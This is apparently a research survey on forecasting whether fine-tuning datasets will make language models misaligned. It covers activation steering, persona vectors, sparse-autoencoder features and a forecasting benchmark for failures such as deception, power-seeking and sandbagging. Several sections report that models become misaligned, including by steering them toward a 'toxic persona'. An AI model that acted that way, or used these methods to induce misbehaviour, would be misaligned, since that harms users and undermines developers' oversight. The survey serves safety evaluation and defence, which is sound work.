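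The possibility that a model has a hidden tendency to misbehave affects which surrogate model is suitable. If a developer treats successive checkpoints as ranked levels in Kennedy and O'Hagan's method, the earlier checkpoints add nothing to the prediction once the developer has tested the latest one. Suppose one run has misbehaviour rates of 8, 12 and 1 percent at three successive checkpoints, and another has a rate of 1 percent at all three. Other things being equal, the method would make the same prediction for both runs, although most reviewers would want to look more closely at the first.

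A developer could avoid this by giving the surrogate model each checkpoint's result as a separate input, or by adding the highest rate measured during the run. But the highest of several noisy measurements tends to be too high. If a run's true rate never changes and the errors at its ten checkpoints are independent and normally distributed, the highest measurement is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the true rate. The developer should therefore compare it with the highest measurements from other runs that had the same number of checkpoints.

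### Different results from the same settings

Seed noise affects emergent misalignment too, so *Open problems in emergent misalignment* recommends training at least a couple of models for every setup. Three of Schreiber and Goldstein's 12 models looked safe with one seed and unsafe with the other. In the 235-billion-parameter model, the last checkpoint before misalignment was at step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other.

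Ye and colleagues retrained the 1.7-billion-parameter model on 540 datasets from their follow-up collection, covering 18 behaviours. Only 66 percent met the strict rule for causing their side effect a second time, and 75 percent raised the behaviour above the untrained model's level. Yet the first and second scores had a correlation of 0.96. Many datasets had small effects close to the rule's threshold, so a slight change in score was enough to move them across it. A proxy can therefore give very consistent scores and still be unreliable for pass-or-fail decisions.

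We should expect some of the scores not to reproduce, because Ye and colleagues selected the datasets for their high first scores, and some of those were high by luck. A developer that retests only the runs that looked bad should likewise expect some of the bad results not to reproduce.

About a quarter of the side effects failed to reappear when the same model was retrained, while 18 percent failed to appear in a model eight times larger. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the retraining used a different grader and more behaviours. But they suggest that randomness, rather than model size, may explain many of the failures to transfer.

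If a side effect appears with only some seeds, repeating the small run could improve the proxy more than using a somewhat larger model. For example, if a dataset causes a side effect in the small model with 70 percent of seeds, one run would miss it 30 percent of the time, but three runs would all miss it only 2.7 percent of the time. Repetition would not help with data like the insecure code, which had no significant effect on most of the smaller models with either seed.

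## Can changing a model's activations stand in for training it?

Small models may not show side effects that appear in larger ones, and most did not when trained on the insecure-code data. Activation steering avoids this problem because the developer tests the full-size model. Instead of training the model on a dataset, the developer adds a vector to its internal activations while it answers test questions, choosing the vector to imitate the effect of training. Steering can make a model misbehave, but it is much less clear whether developers can use it to predict the effects of training on a particular dataset.

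### Why a vector might imitate training

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and the activations are the numbers that one layer hands to the next. Qwen2.5-14B, for example, has 48 layers and 5,120 such numbers per token. If *h* is the list of activations at some layer, steering replaces it with

h′ = h + α · v

where *v* is a fixed direction and α sets the strength. The weights stay the same.

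Fine-tuning changes the weights, which changes the activations too. If a layer multiplies its input *u* by a matrix W, and training changes W to W + ΔW, the layer's output changes by ΔW·u. This change usually varies with the input, so no single vector can reproduce it. The simplest kind of update is an exception. If ΔW has rank one, it is the product of two vectors, b·aᵀ, and the output changes by

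ΔW · u = (a · u) · b.

The change always points along *b*, and only its size depends on the input. Steering along *b* uses a constant size instead, which is a good approximation if a·u is similar for all the test questions.

Developers often fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves memory by restricting the weight update ΔW to a low rank. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites earlier work in which a single rank-one update was enough to cause emergent misalignment.

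Most fine-tuning changes many layers at once, and a later layer with new weights may respond differently to the same activations. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) compared the overall activation shift from training Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with a misalignment direction, defined as the difference between average activations on misaligned and aligned answers. The cosine between the two was 0.17 for a rank-1 update, 0.11 for rank 32, and −0.10 for full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights.

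A cosine of 0.17 is well above the value for a random direction, but the misalignment direction accounted for only about 3 percent of the squared length of the shift (0.17² ≈ 0.03). A vector that captures the average effect of training could therefore consist mostly of changes unrelated to safety. The sign of the cosine also depended on the texts used to measure it. On a second set of texts, the cosines for the instruction-tuned model were negative at every rank, though still lowest for full fine-tuning.

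### Manipulating Data Features

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to forecast side effects by steering with a summary of the training data. Their method, Manipulating Data Features, has four steps:

1. Run each training example through the model before fine-tuning, and record the activations at the example's last token in every layer.
2. Average these activations over the examples, which gives one vector per layer.
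3. Ask the model the test questions while adding α times each vector to the activations in its layer.
4. Score the answers. The rate of the unwanted behaviour is the forecast for the trained model.

Steering vectors usually come from comparing examples with and without a behaviour. This method makes no such comparison, so the average includes everything the examples have in common, such as their language and format.

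The main test used datasets that look innocuous but change a model's favourite animal, leader or place. People and language models had screened out examples with any apparent connection to the target. The results for Qwen3-14B are below, with the changes also given in log-odds:

| Target | Before training | After training | Forecast | Actual change in log-odds | Forecast change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
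| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% | +1.0 | +0.8 |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% | +0.8 | +1.0 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% | +6.4 | +1.0 |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% | −4.5 | +0.4 |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK were close. The forecast for Reagan was in the right direction but far too small, and the one for New York was in the wrong direction. All four forecast changes were between 0.4 and 1.0, while the actual changes ranged from −4.5 to +6.4. A surrogate model could not have corrected the forecasts by multiplying them all by the same number, because the right multiplier would have been about 1.3 for pandas, 6.4 for Reagan and negative for New York.

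Almost any fine-tuning seems to have removed the model's preference for New York, which partly explains the New York result. Fine-tuning on ordinary data lowered the preference to 0.8 percent, slightly below its level after fine-tuning on the biased data. The vector may have captured the effect of the bias but not the effect of fine-tuning in general. If so, a developer could use steering to forecast how the effects of two datasets differ, and do one reference run on ordinary data to measure the effect they share.

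The Reagan result suggests a limit on how large an effect steering can imitate. With 256 training examples in the average, the forecast was 16.6 percent at α = 1 and 17.6 percent at α = 2, then fell to 10.0 percent at α = 3. Steering this strong makes the model produce repetitive nonsense, so the forecast stays far below the 98.4 percent that training produced.

In the tests on safety, the untrained Qwen3-14B gave unsafe responses to 40.75 percent of attack prompts:

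| Training data | Unsafe after training | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions that include safety topics | 41.85% | 47.25% |
| Instructions without safety topics | 44.85% | 52.10% |
| Secure code | 47.85% | 45.05% |
| Insecure code | 45.40% | 44.85% |

The method correctly forecast a rise in the unsafe rate for all four datasets, but it ranked only two of the six pairs correctly. A developer who followed its ranking and could review only one of these runs would have chosen the instructions without safety topics. The secure code raised the unsafe rate most, but the method ranked it third.

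These results also depend on how Wang and colleagues chose α. They tried values between 0 and 8 and used "the best result" as the forecast. A developer forecasting a new run doesn't know the outcome, so it cannot choose the α that comes closest to it. In the safety tests, "best" seems to have meant highest. For instructions without safety topics, they reported 52.1 percent at α = 2, although α = 1 gave 46.9 percent, which is closer to the true 44.85. A developer could always take the highest result, but then it could never forecast a fall, because α = 0 gives the untrained model's result.

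The direction of the vector did not always matter either. For instructions that include safety topics, subtracting the vector at α = −2 raised the unsafe rate to 48.0 percent, slightly more than adding it did. That rise may come more from disturbing the model than from the content of the data. A fairer test would fix α in advance and compare forecasts with outcomes on hundreds of datasets, such as those Ye and colleagues collected.

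For the panda data, the method took 449 GPU-seconds on Qwen3-14B, compared with 2,519 for LoRA training. In the other published comparisons, it took between 9 and 27 percent as long as training. The steered model still has to answer the test questions, so the proportional saving would be smaller in a full review, where evaluation takes much of the effort.

### Projecting a dataset onto a persona vector

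A developer worried about a specific trait can look for that trait instead of summarising the whole dataset. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues represented a trait such as sycophancy by the difference between a model's average activations when it shows the trait and when it does not. They used this persona vector, *v*, to score training examples by their projection difference:

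score = v · [ a(x, y) − a(x, y′) ]

where *x* is the prompt, *y* is the response in the training data, *y′* is the response the model would have given anyway, and *a* is the average activation on each. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the training responses project 5 units onto a vector for malice and the model's own responses project 1. The score is 4, so training would push the model towards malice. If the model's own responses already projected 5 units, the score would be zero and the data would have little to teach it.

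Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, showed what this test leaves out. They started from influence functions, which estimate how much one training example changes a behaviour. Apart from its sign, the estimate is

g_behaviourᵀ · H⁻¹ · g_example

where the two *g* terms are gradients of the behaviour and of the example's loss with respect to the weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Here the behaviour is the model's activation along *v*. Three approximations turn this into the projection difference:

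- Replace H with the identity matrix, which treats the loss as equally curved in every direction.
- Do the same with the matrix that describes how a weight change made for the training prompt affects activations on the test prompt.
- Replace the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations by the difference between the training response and the model's own response.

The result is a rough estimate of the effect of one small training step. It contains no learning rate, training length or training method.

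Kowal and colleagues tested such scores on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using datasets in which half the examples were flawed. Retraining without the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced the misbehaviour. Their full calculation worked best, but the simpler scores were competitive in many settings. Scoring 1,000 examples took 142 seconds with the projection difference and 1,170 seconds with the full calculation.

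This is good evidence that the projection can find harmful examples within a dataset. A developer choosing runs to review instead needs to predict which of several datasets will produce the worst model. A dataset could contain many high-scoring examples and still have little effect after training.

### Features linked to emergent misalignment

OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* found useful directions without choosing a trait in advance. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes activations as a combination of directions, or features, with only a few active at a time. Of GPT-4o's 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activation rose most in misaligned models and steered the original model with each. The feature with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called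 it "toxic persona". The rise in its activation after fine-tuning separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one.

The feature can also become more active before a test detects misbehaviour. When 5 percent of the training data was insecure code or bad health advice, the feature was already substantially more active, although the standard test found no misaligned answers. Misaligned answers appeared at 25 percent bad health advice and 75 percent insecure code. Measuring the feature's activity requires a trained model, so it could make a review more sensitive but cannot replace the training run.

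A second test in the OpenAI paper can be run before training. The researchers steered the original model with the toxic persona feature and measured the loss on each dataset. If steering lowers the loss on a dataset, training on that dataset can lower it too by making the feature more active. The loss fell on all the incorrect-advice datasets and rose on almost all the correct-advice ones. The test's area under the precision-recall curve for telling the two kinds apart was 0.91 when averaged over 6,000 prompts and 0.82 on single prompts, where 1 is perfect.

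For weak steering, the change in loss is α times the product of *v* and the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations. The projection difference approximates the same product, so the two tests would probably fail in similar cases. OpenAI's result may also be somewhat optimistic because its researchers selected the feature using models trained on incorrect advice from the same collection. And separating correct from incorrect advice is easier than estimating how misaligned a model will become.

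Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They also found features that caused misalignment, but how much a feature's activation rose after fine-tuning did not predict how strongly it affected behaviour. They then searched a million web documents and fine-tuned models on the ones that most activated the harmful features. These documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but AI-written questions and answers based on the same content did. Screening text by its feature activations would therefore have raised false alarms about the web documents.

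Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tried to forecast misalignment from the first training step. For each of 75 prompts, Nadaf calculated how much that step would raise the probability of a misaligned answer relative to an aligned one. These values correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the changes during training, up to 375 steps. But the values for insecure code correlated at 0.99 with those for the same code presented as educational, and a first step on harmless chat had a larger effect than one on insecure code. The forecast mostly identified which prompts were easy to shift, so it is little help in deciding which run to review.

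*An Emergent Mirage* found no reliable internal sign of emergent misalignment. In its experiments, misaligned models seemed to recover almost immediately when trained on aligned examples, but this was largely because the responses differed in length. Nadaf replies that only the data written for the recovery phase had the length problem, and that the paper's internal measurements lacked a matched control.

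### Does steering cause misbehaviour in the same way as training?

Steering can produce more misbehaviour than training. Vetter and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B with a single feature and got misaligned answers 62 percent of the time, while fine-tuning reached at most 35 percent in any of their models. Nadaf extracted a small set of directions from Qwen2.5-14B before any fine-tuning and added them at increasing strengths. The misalignment rate rose from 0 to 0.3, 5.6, 19.8 and finally 45.4 percent, compared with 27.7 percent after fine-tuning on bad advice.

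These experiments show that the directions can cause misalignment. They don't provide a forecast, because Nadaf could have matched almost any rate between 0 and 45 percent by choosing a suitable α. To make a forecast, a developer would have to estimate α from earlier runs that had both a steering test and a full review.

Removing a direction from a trained model is a better test of whether training relied on it. When Nadaf removed the same directions from the fine-tuned model while it answered, misalignment fell by only 36 percent. The trained model may have produced the same behaviour in other ways, or the removal may have been too weak.

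Drake and Eberstadt found a larger mismatch between steering and training. They built a persona vector with Chen and Arditi's procedure and added it to Qwen2.5-32B, which raised misalignment to 11.5 percent. They then removed the same vector from a model misaligned by training on bad medical advice, and misalignment did not fall. Removing the direction estimated from that model's own answers did reduce misalignment, from 21 to 10 percent.

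They also built directions from the model's activations on the text of four harmful datasets, before fine-tuning. These directions had almost no overlap with the misalignment direction, and none caused more misalignment than a random vector. This is a problem for Manipulating Data Features, which also relies on activations on the training text from a model that hasn't been fine-tuned, although the two methods differ in detail.

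### Steering during training can have the opposite effect

Subtracting a misalignment direction from a finished model usually reduces its misbehaviour, as OpenAI showed with the toxic persona feature. But when Drake and Eberstadt subtracted one during full fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B on bad medical advice, misalignment increased. An early version of the experiment, with one seed per arm, reported a rise from 24 to 51 percent. The current version has three seeds at each of two model sizes, and misalignment rose in all six.

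The table compares these results with experiments that project a direction out during training, which means setting the activations' component along it to zero:

| Intervention during training | Training | Misalignment without it | With it | With a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the direction | 7B, full fine-tuning, medical advice | 24.2% | 49.7% | 15.5–19.4% |
| Subtract the direction | 32B, full fine-tuning, medical advice | 19.2% | 28.4% | 12.0% |
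| Project the direction out | 32B, LoRA, insecure code | 4.75% | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| Project several directions out | 14B, LoRA, bad advice | 27.7% | 0.0% | 27.5% |

One possible reason is that training can compensate for a subtraction. Suppose fitting the data requires an activation of 3 along the direction, and the developer subtracts 4 throughout training. The weights then have to produce an activation of 7. If the developer stops subtracting when training ends, the activation stays at 7, which is 4 more than it would have been without the intervention. Training can't compensate for projection in this way, because projection sets the component to zero whatever the weights are.

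Drake and Eberstadt offer an explanation based on the data. They think that insecure code makes the misalignment direction a convenient shortcut, so a model can learn the task another way if the shortcut is blocked. With bad medical advice, they think the direction is part of a solution spread across many weights, and training counteracts the intervention. We cannot use the table to choose between these explanations, because its rows differ in the intervention, the training method and the data.

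Steering towards misalignment during training did not work as expected either. When Drake and Eberstadt added the misalignment direction during full fine-tuning of the 32B model on insecure code, 0.50 percent of answers were misaligned, the same share as without it. A developer should therefore not use steering on a finished model to predict what the same steering would do during training.

### What the training method does to ρ

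A steering test on the untrained model takes account of the data but not of how the developer will train on it. It gives the same reading for a LoRA run and a full fine-tuning run on the same dataset. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiments on Qwen2.5-32B, the results of the two methods were very different for one dataset and similar for another:

| Training data | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
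| Insecure code | 3.41% | 0.34% |
| Bad medical advice | 25.1% | 22.1% |

On the log-odds scale, the two datasets differ by 2.25 under LoRA and 4.42 under full fine-tuning. A proxy that ignores the training method gives the same difference between the datasets in both cases, so the scale factor ρ in the co-kriging formula would have to be about twice as large for full fine-tuning. The exact ratio is uncertain because the medical figures come from one seed per method, while the code figures are averages over four.

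A developer that relied on results from full fine-tuning could think a LoRA run is safer than it is. It would expect 0.34 percent misaligned answers after training on insecure code, and would underestimate the rate by a factor of ten. The rank of the LoRA update can also matter. At one learning rate and with one seed, misalignment fell from 10.4 percent at rank 1 to 1.3 percent at rank 64, though the 7B and 14B models showed no such pattern.

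A correction estimated on one model may not apply to another. OpenAI's paper reports misalignment in GPT-4o after training on insecure code, and its appendix specifies full fine-tuning, which left Qwen2.5-32B almost unaffected. Drake and Eberstadt had wondered whether OpenAI used full fine-tuning. They suggest that insecure code might be closer to general misalignment in GPT-4o's internal representations, but they have no way to measure this.

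A developer could give each training method its own ρ, but ten reviews are too few to estimate even one ρ precisely, and splitting them between two methods would leave both values very uncertain. Adding the method as an input and letting the proxy's effect depend on it has the same problem, because each method's effect must still be estimated from those ten reviews. It would be simpler to use steering only to compare runs that share a starting model and a training method, and to test a new method with a small training run that uses it.

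## Can the effects of training be forecast by reading the data?

Steering forecasts, such as those by Wang and colleagues, need access to a model's activations. The measure in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) needs it too, because it predicts misbehaviour from how close a question lies to the training data in activation space. An outside assessor, or a customer fine-tuning a commercial model, rarely has that access. A forecast made by reading the training data needs only that data, so a developer could get one for every run before any training began.

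### A benchmark for forecasts

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset would make a particular failure mode more common. The questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes, including deception, power-seeking and sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). Ten of the datasets each show one kind of bad behaviour in one field, such as a business adviser that praises every plan. Six contain correct answers to factual questions. The other 16 are samples from two real fine-tuning collections, and ten of these have flawed examples mixed in.

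To find the answers, they fine-tuned the models and gave them 200 multiple-choice questions for each failure mode, with one misaligned option per question. Each model answered every question 20 times. A failure mode counted as having emerged if two conditions held:

- Comparing each question before and after fine-tuning, the misaligned option had become significantly more common (a one-sided paired Wilcoxon test, p < 0.05).
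- The average increase was larger than *m* + *K*·*s*, where *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the same model's change after training on the six factual datasets.

They set *K* for each model so that, on average, no more than 5 percent of results on factual datasets not used for calibration would count as failures. If factual data raised a model's sycophancy by 0.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4, and *K* were 3, an increase would have to exceed 1.7 points to count as a failure. The second condition is necessary because a rise of half a point can satisfy the first. It also corrects for the general effect of fine-tuning, which Ye and colleagues' transfer rates did not.

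This definition is based on how much misbehaviour rises, but developers usually set limits on its level. A model that goes from 0.2 to 1 percent can therefore count as a failure even though one that stays at 15 percent does not. Of the failures that emerged outside the factual datasets, 15 percent involved a rise of less than one percentage point.

Chen and colleagues held out the five most capable models and nine of the datasets for testing, and fitted their forecaster on other models and data. The failure emerged for 95 of the 426 test questions (22 percent). However, the questions come from only 27 fine-tuning runs, so they are far from independent.

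### Four inputs and a logistic regression

The forecaster starts with an AI agent that samples 100 to 200 of a dataset's 1,000 examples, searches for suspicious patterns and writes a report of up to 200 words. A second model reads the report, some raw examples and the definition of a failure mode. It then scores from 0 to 100 how coherently the data pushes towards that failure. These scores provide two of the four inputs:

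- **Base rate:** how often the failure mode emerged in the runs used for fitting.
- **Coherence:** the dataset's score for the failure mode in question.
- **Breadth:** the dataset's highest coherence score for any failure mode.
- **Susceptibility:** how often the model chose the misaligned option before fine-tuning.

A logistic regression combines them into a probability *p*:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = −1.97 + 0.96 · base rate − 0.50 · coherence + 2.40 · breadth − 0.19 · susceptibility

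Each input is measured in standard deviations from its average. If all four inputs are average, the forecast is 12 percent. Coherence and breadth have a correlation of 0.97, so they nearly always move together. If both are one standard deviation above average, the forecast is 48 percent, and if both are one standard deviation below, it is 2 percent.

The negative weight on coherence is only a result of its overlap with breadth, and does not mean that data promoting deception makes deception less likely. The forecasts were just as good without coherence. Breadth matters so much because a dataset that causes one failure tends to cause several. Breadth had a 0.79 correlation with the number of failure modes that emerged.

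Anyone building a surrogate model can also learn from Chen and colleagues' choice of a simple regression. More flexible methods did better on new datasets when the models were as weak as those used for fitting, but worse on the five stronger models. Chen and colleagues avoided choosing one of these methods by leaving out one whole model at a time in their comparison.

### How accurate the forecasts were

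AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a forecaster ranks failures above harmless cases. The curve plots the share of failures the forecaster flags against the share of harmless cases it flags, as the flagging threshold changes. This area is the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen harmless case, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The AUC in the reward-hacking forecasts is the same measure.

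| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Each model forecasting its own fine-tuning | 0.448 |
| Frontier models, prompted directly | 0.48–0.65 |
| An open model fine-tuned on the forecasting task | 0.682 |
| Base rate of the failure mode alone | 0.713 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the four inputs | 0.785 |
| Logistic regression on the four inputs | 0.801 |

The Brier score measures how accurate the probabilities are. It is the average of (p − y)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *y* is 1 if the failure emerged and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. A forecast of 90 percent has a squared error of 0.01 if the failure emerges and 0.81 if it doesn't. Always forecasting the overall rate of 22 percent would score 0.173 on this test. The logistic regression scored 0.134, about 23 percent lower. Given the same inputs, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases well but scored 0.206, which is worse than always forecasting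 the overall rate.

Plain accuracy is misleading here because a forecaster that never predicts a failure would be right 78 percent of the time. Balanced accuracy avoids this by averaging the percentage of failures and the percentage of harmless cases that the forecaster identifies correctly. The logistic regression reached a balanced accuracy of 69.7 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted directly, reached 48.8 percent.

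That last result contrasts with the study by Ye and colleagues, in which the same model named a side effect correctly in 86 percent of trials, compared with 63 percent for human researchers. But every dataset in that study had a side effect, and the task was to identify it. Chen and colleagues asked whether there would be a side effect at all, which is closer to what a developer needs to know.

The models in the test were weaker than the frontier models that forecast for them, so their poor self-forecasts may be due to weaker forecasting ability and don't show that they lack knowledge of themselves.

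The base rate gives every dataset the same forecast for a given failure mode, so its AUROC of 0.713 reflects only that some failure modes are more common than others. Within a single failure mode, its AUROC is exactly 0.5, while the full forecaster reaches 0.79, compared with 0.70 if it uses only the base rate and susceptibility. Performance within a failure mode is the fairest measure of what reading the data adds for a developer comparing datasets.

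Reading the data did not help predict which models a dataset would affect, or how. Three of the four inputs to Chen and colleagues' forecaster are the same for every model, and the fourth has little influence. They accept that the forecaster mostly estimates how hazardous a dataset is.

### What an AUROC of 0.80 is worth

Suppose a developer screens 100 runs for sycophancy, and 22 of them would fail a full review. The developer reviews every run whose forecast is above a threshold and passes the rest. The table assumes that the forecasts have an AUROC of 0.80 and that, on a suitable scale, they are normally distributed with the same spread for failing and harmless runs.

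| Share of failing runs caught | Runs flagged | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Failure rate among passed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 11 | 11 | 9 | 14% |
| 70% | 35 | 15 | 7 | 20 | 10% |
| 90% | 62 | 20 | 2 | 42 | 6% |
| 95% | 74 | 21 | 1 | 53 | 4% |

With 35 reviews, the developer would miss seven failing runs, about one in ten of the runs it passed. To miss only one failing run, it would have to review about three quarters of all runs. The real figures are probably slightly worse, because the best threshold under this assumption would give a balanced accuracy of 72 percent instead of 69.7.

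The forecast is much better at choosing a few runs to review. If the developer can review only five runs and picks those with the highest forecasts, nearly four of them would be failing runs, compared with about one if it picked five at random. The other 18 failing runs would still go unreviewed.

The failure rate of 22 percent comes from a benchmark with many deliberately flawed datasets. If only 5 of 100 runs would fail, the threshold in the second row would flag about 28 runs, including three or four of the failures. The developer would have to lower every forecast by about 1.7 on the log-odds scale to match the new rate, so a forecast of 48 percent would become 15 percent.

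### Adding a small run to the reading

Chen and colleagues also gave three prompted frontier models a table showing how weaker models had changed after training on the same dataset. The table raised the AUROC of the frontier models' forecasts from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76. Most of the gain came from the first weaker model, and the forecasts got slightly worse with more than about seven weaker models. For a developer, this suggests doing one small run on each of many datasets instead of several on each of a few.

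However, "weaker" in this experiment meant a lower score on a capability index, not a smaller model. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, counted as weaker than a Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion. The result therefore doesn't show how much a developer would gain from runs that take little computation.

The logistic regression still did better, although it used no small runs. Chen and colleagues did not add the weaker models' results to it as a fifth input, which would be the natural next test for a surrogate model. The gain would depend on whether reading the data and using small runs fail on different datasets. Both may fail on the same ones, since the side effects that were hardest to predict in Ye and colleagues' study also carried over least often between models.

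Combining properties of the data with measurements from a short trial run predicts ordinary performance well. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) described each run by 14 properties of its dataset, such as repetition and vocabulary, and ten measurements from a 100-step trial run. On 370 new runs of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the typical error in predicted benchmark accuracy was 1.47 percentage points. But the predictor was trained on well over 900 other completed runs, and benchmark accuracy is easier to measure than a rare side effect.

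A trial run also shows how strongly a model picks up the behaviour in its data, which depends on the training settings and isn't visible in the text. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic advice about one subject and tested them on others. They found that

Φ⁻¹(p_other) ≈ a + b · Φ⁻¹(p_trained)

where *p_trained* is the rate of bad answers on the subject of the training data, *p_other* is the rate on another subject, and Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into standard deviations of a normal distribution. With invented values of *a* = −1 and *b* = 0.6, a model that gives bad answers 50 percent of the time on the trained subject would do so 16 percent of the time on the other. At 90 percent, the rate on the other subject would be 41 percent.

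Changing the learning rate, the weight decay or the length of training mostly moved models along the same line. So a developer could fit the line on earlier runs, measure a new model's behaviour on the subject of its training data, and use the line to forecast its behaviour elsewhere. When Mukherjee and colleagues predicted each model's behaviour from the other four models, the median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy but only 0.67 for unsafe advice.

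The line differs for each pair of subjects, and some settings change it. Training only three late layers of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model lowered the slope for unsafe advice by a median of 0.28. LoRA and full fine-tuning gave similar slopes, differing by at most 0.13. This agrees with Drake and Eberstadt's result for bad medical advice. However, they found a tenfold difference for insecure code, which Mukherjee and colleagues did not test.

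### What the forecasting benchmark leaves out

Every result in Chen and colleagues' benchmark comes from supervised fine-tuning on about 1,000 examples, with one training recipe per model. The forecaster doesn't take the recipe as an input, so it would give the same forecast for a gentle run and an aggressive one on the same data. The effects of reinforcement learning are harder to forecast, because the model produces its own training responses and nobody can read them in advance.

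Many of the flaws in the benchmark were also easy for a careful reader to find. In its report on the sycophantic business data, the agent identified the problem in 98 to 100 percent of the examples. Subtler flaws are harder to find. When an AI classifier searched a mixed dataset for deliberately poor coding answers, it found 2 percent of them on its own and 21 percent with the forecaster's help. A reader looking for bad content could also miss the minor features of the data that mattered in *An Emergent Mirage*.

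Choosing a bad answer from a list is also different from misbehaving in conversation. Chen and colleagues compared the two indirectly by using the forecaster to clean a dataset. They removed 244 of 1,000 examples from UltraChat, one of the real collections, and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the rest. Another model then held 1,500 conversations of up to 30 turns with each version, and a judge rated how concerning GPT-4.1's behaviour was on a scale from 1 to 10. The average was 2.82 before fine-tuning, 2.95 after training on all the data and 2.91 after training on the cleaned data. The difference of 0.04 between the two fine-tuned versions is too small to distinguish from zero. In less complete audits with ten turns, the cleaned version did no better than the uncleaned one.

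Even on the multiple-choice questions, removing 244 examples at random worked better for GPT-4.1 than removing those the forecaster selected, though it worked worse for two other models. These results are stronger evidence against the cleaning method than against the forecasts, because UltraChat had little misalignment to remove and finding the responsible examples is harder than judging a whole dataset. But the forecasts have only been scored against multiple-choice results, so their accuracy for open-ended behaviour is unknown.

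### Training a model to predict its own fine-tuning

A developer could try to see directly how a model would behave after training, instead of asking for a probability. The simplest way is to put some of the training examples in the prompt and then ask an unrelated question. This is called in-context learning, and it leaves the weights unchanged.

Reading the data in a prompt is a poor substitute for fine-tuning when the question is far from the examples. Emergent misalignment often appears after a model is fine-tuned on flawed data but not after it reads the same data in a prompt. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) showed that it can appear in a prompt, depending on the model and how the data is presented. A Gemini model was given eight harmful answers, either as examples of how to respond or as documents to consult. Its rate of misaligned answers to other questions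 was 30 to 32 percentage points higher with the examples than with the documents, while several other models showed no difference. Telling the Gemini model to continue in the style of the documents raised its rate from 0 to 68 percent. A developer could therefore get very different forecasts from the same data by changing the wording around it.

More examples may not make in-context learning a better predictor of fine-tuning. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two on artificial languages and found that they generalised less similarly as both learned the language better. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) found that in-context learning sometimes generalises better than fine-tuning, so predictions based on it can overestimate as well as underestimate how well a fine-tuned model will generalise.

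A team in the Anthropic Fellows Program tried to close this gap by training a model to respond to examples in its prompt as if it had been fine-tuned on them. The method has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on data from one domain, such as slightly harmful career advice.
2. Ask the copy questions from another domain, such as finance, and record its answers.
3. Show the original model some of the career examples, ask it the finance questions, and train it to give the copy's answers.

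The team used 100 domains of advice and set half of them aside for testing. The other 50 gave 2,500 training pairs from only 50 fine-tuned copies, because each copy could answer questions from every domain. Once trained, the model can forecast the effects of a new dataset without another fine-tuning run.

An AI grader scored the malice of the predicted and actual answers from 0 to 100. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the predictions were closer to the truth than those of an untrained model with the same prompt. They also beat two baselines made by shuffling the actual answers, one of which kept the typical result for each test domain but ignored which dataset the copy had trained on. This held even when both domains in a pair were new.

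With a Qwen2.5 model of 0.5 billion parameters, both baselines beat the predictions. The predicted levels of malice were badly calibrated, but there was also little to predict, because the fine-tuned copies' answers depended almost entirely on the question rather than the training data.

It is not very surprising that training on harmful advice leads to more harmful advice, so the team also tried preferences and trivia. The method did well with a 14-billion-parameter model, but a person could have guessed many of the effects. For example, training a model to say it dreamed of being an artist made it more likely to say it handled stress through creative activities.

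In a less obvious example, the team trained a model to call cities that are now Polish by their former German names, such as Danzig. When asked which country suffers most from aggression and which is too aggressive, the model answered Ukraine and Russia before fine-tuning, and Poland and Germany afterward. The self-predicting model answered Belgium and Montenegro.

The team could not properly test the method on surprising effects because they failed to reproduce any in models of up to 14 billion parameters. They tried datasets that had caused strange behaviour in larger models, and new ones based on historical figures and broad personas. They suspected that their models were too small.

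Ye and colleagues suggest using their datasets to train models to predict such side effects. Self-prediction has not yet been tested on these effects, but it now can be, because most of them also appear in models with 4 and 14 billion parameters, the sizes at which self-prediction worked. Waiting for more capable models to read the data may not be enough, since Ye and colleagues found that larger models were not always better at predicting side effects from it.

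## Which run should be tested next, and with which test?

The proxies give a developer an estimated risk for each run, but the developer still has to decide which runs to review in full. The best choice depends on how many resources a review takes and how harmful it would be to miss a problem, and it changes as results come in.

### When a review is worth its cost

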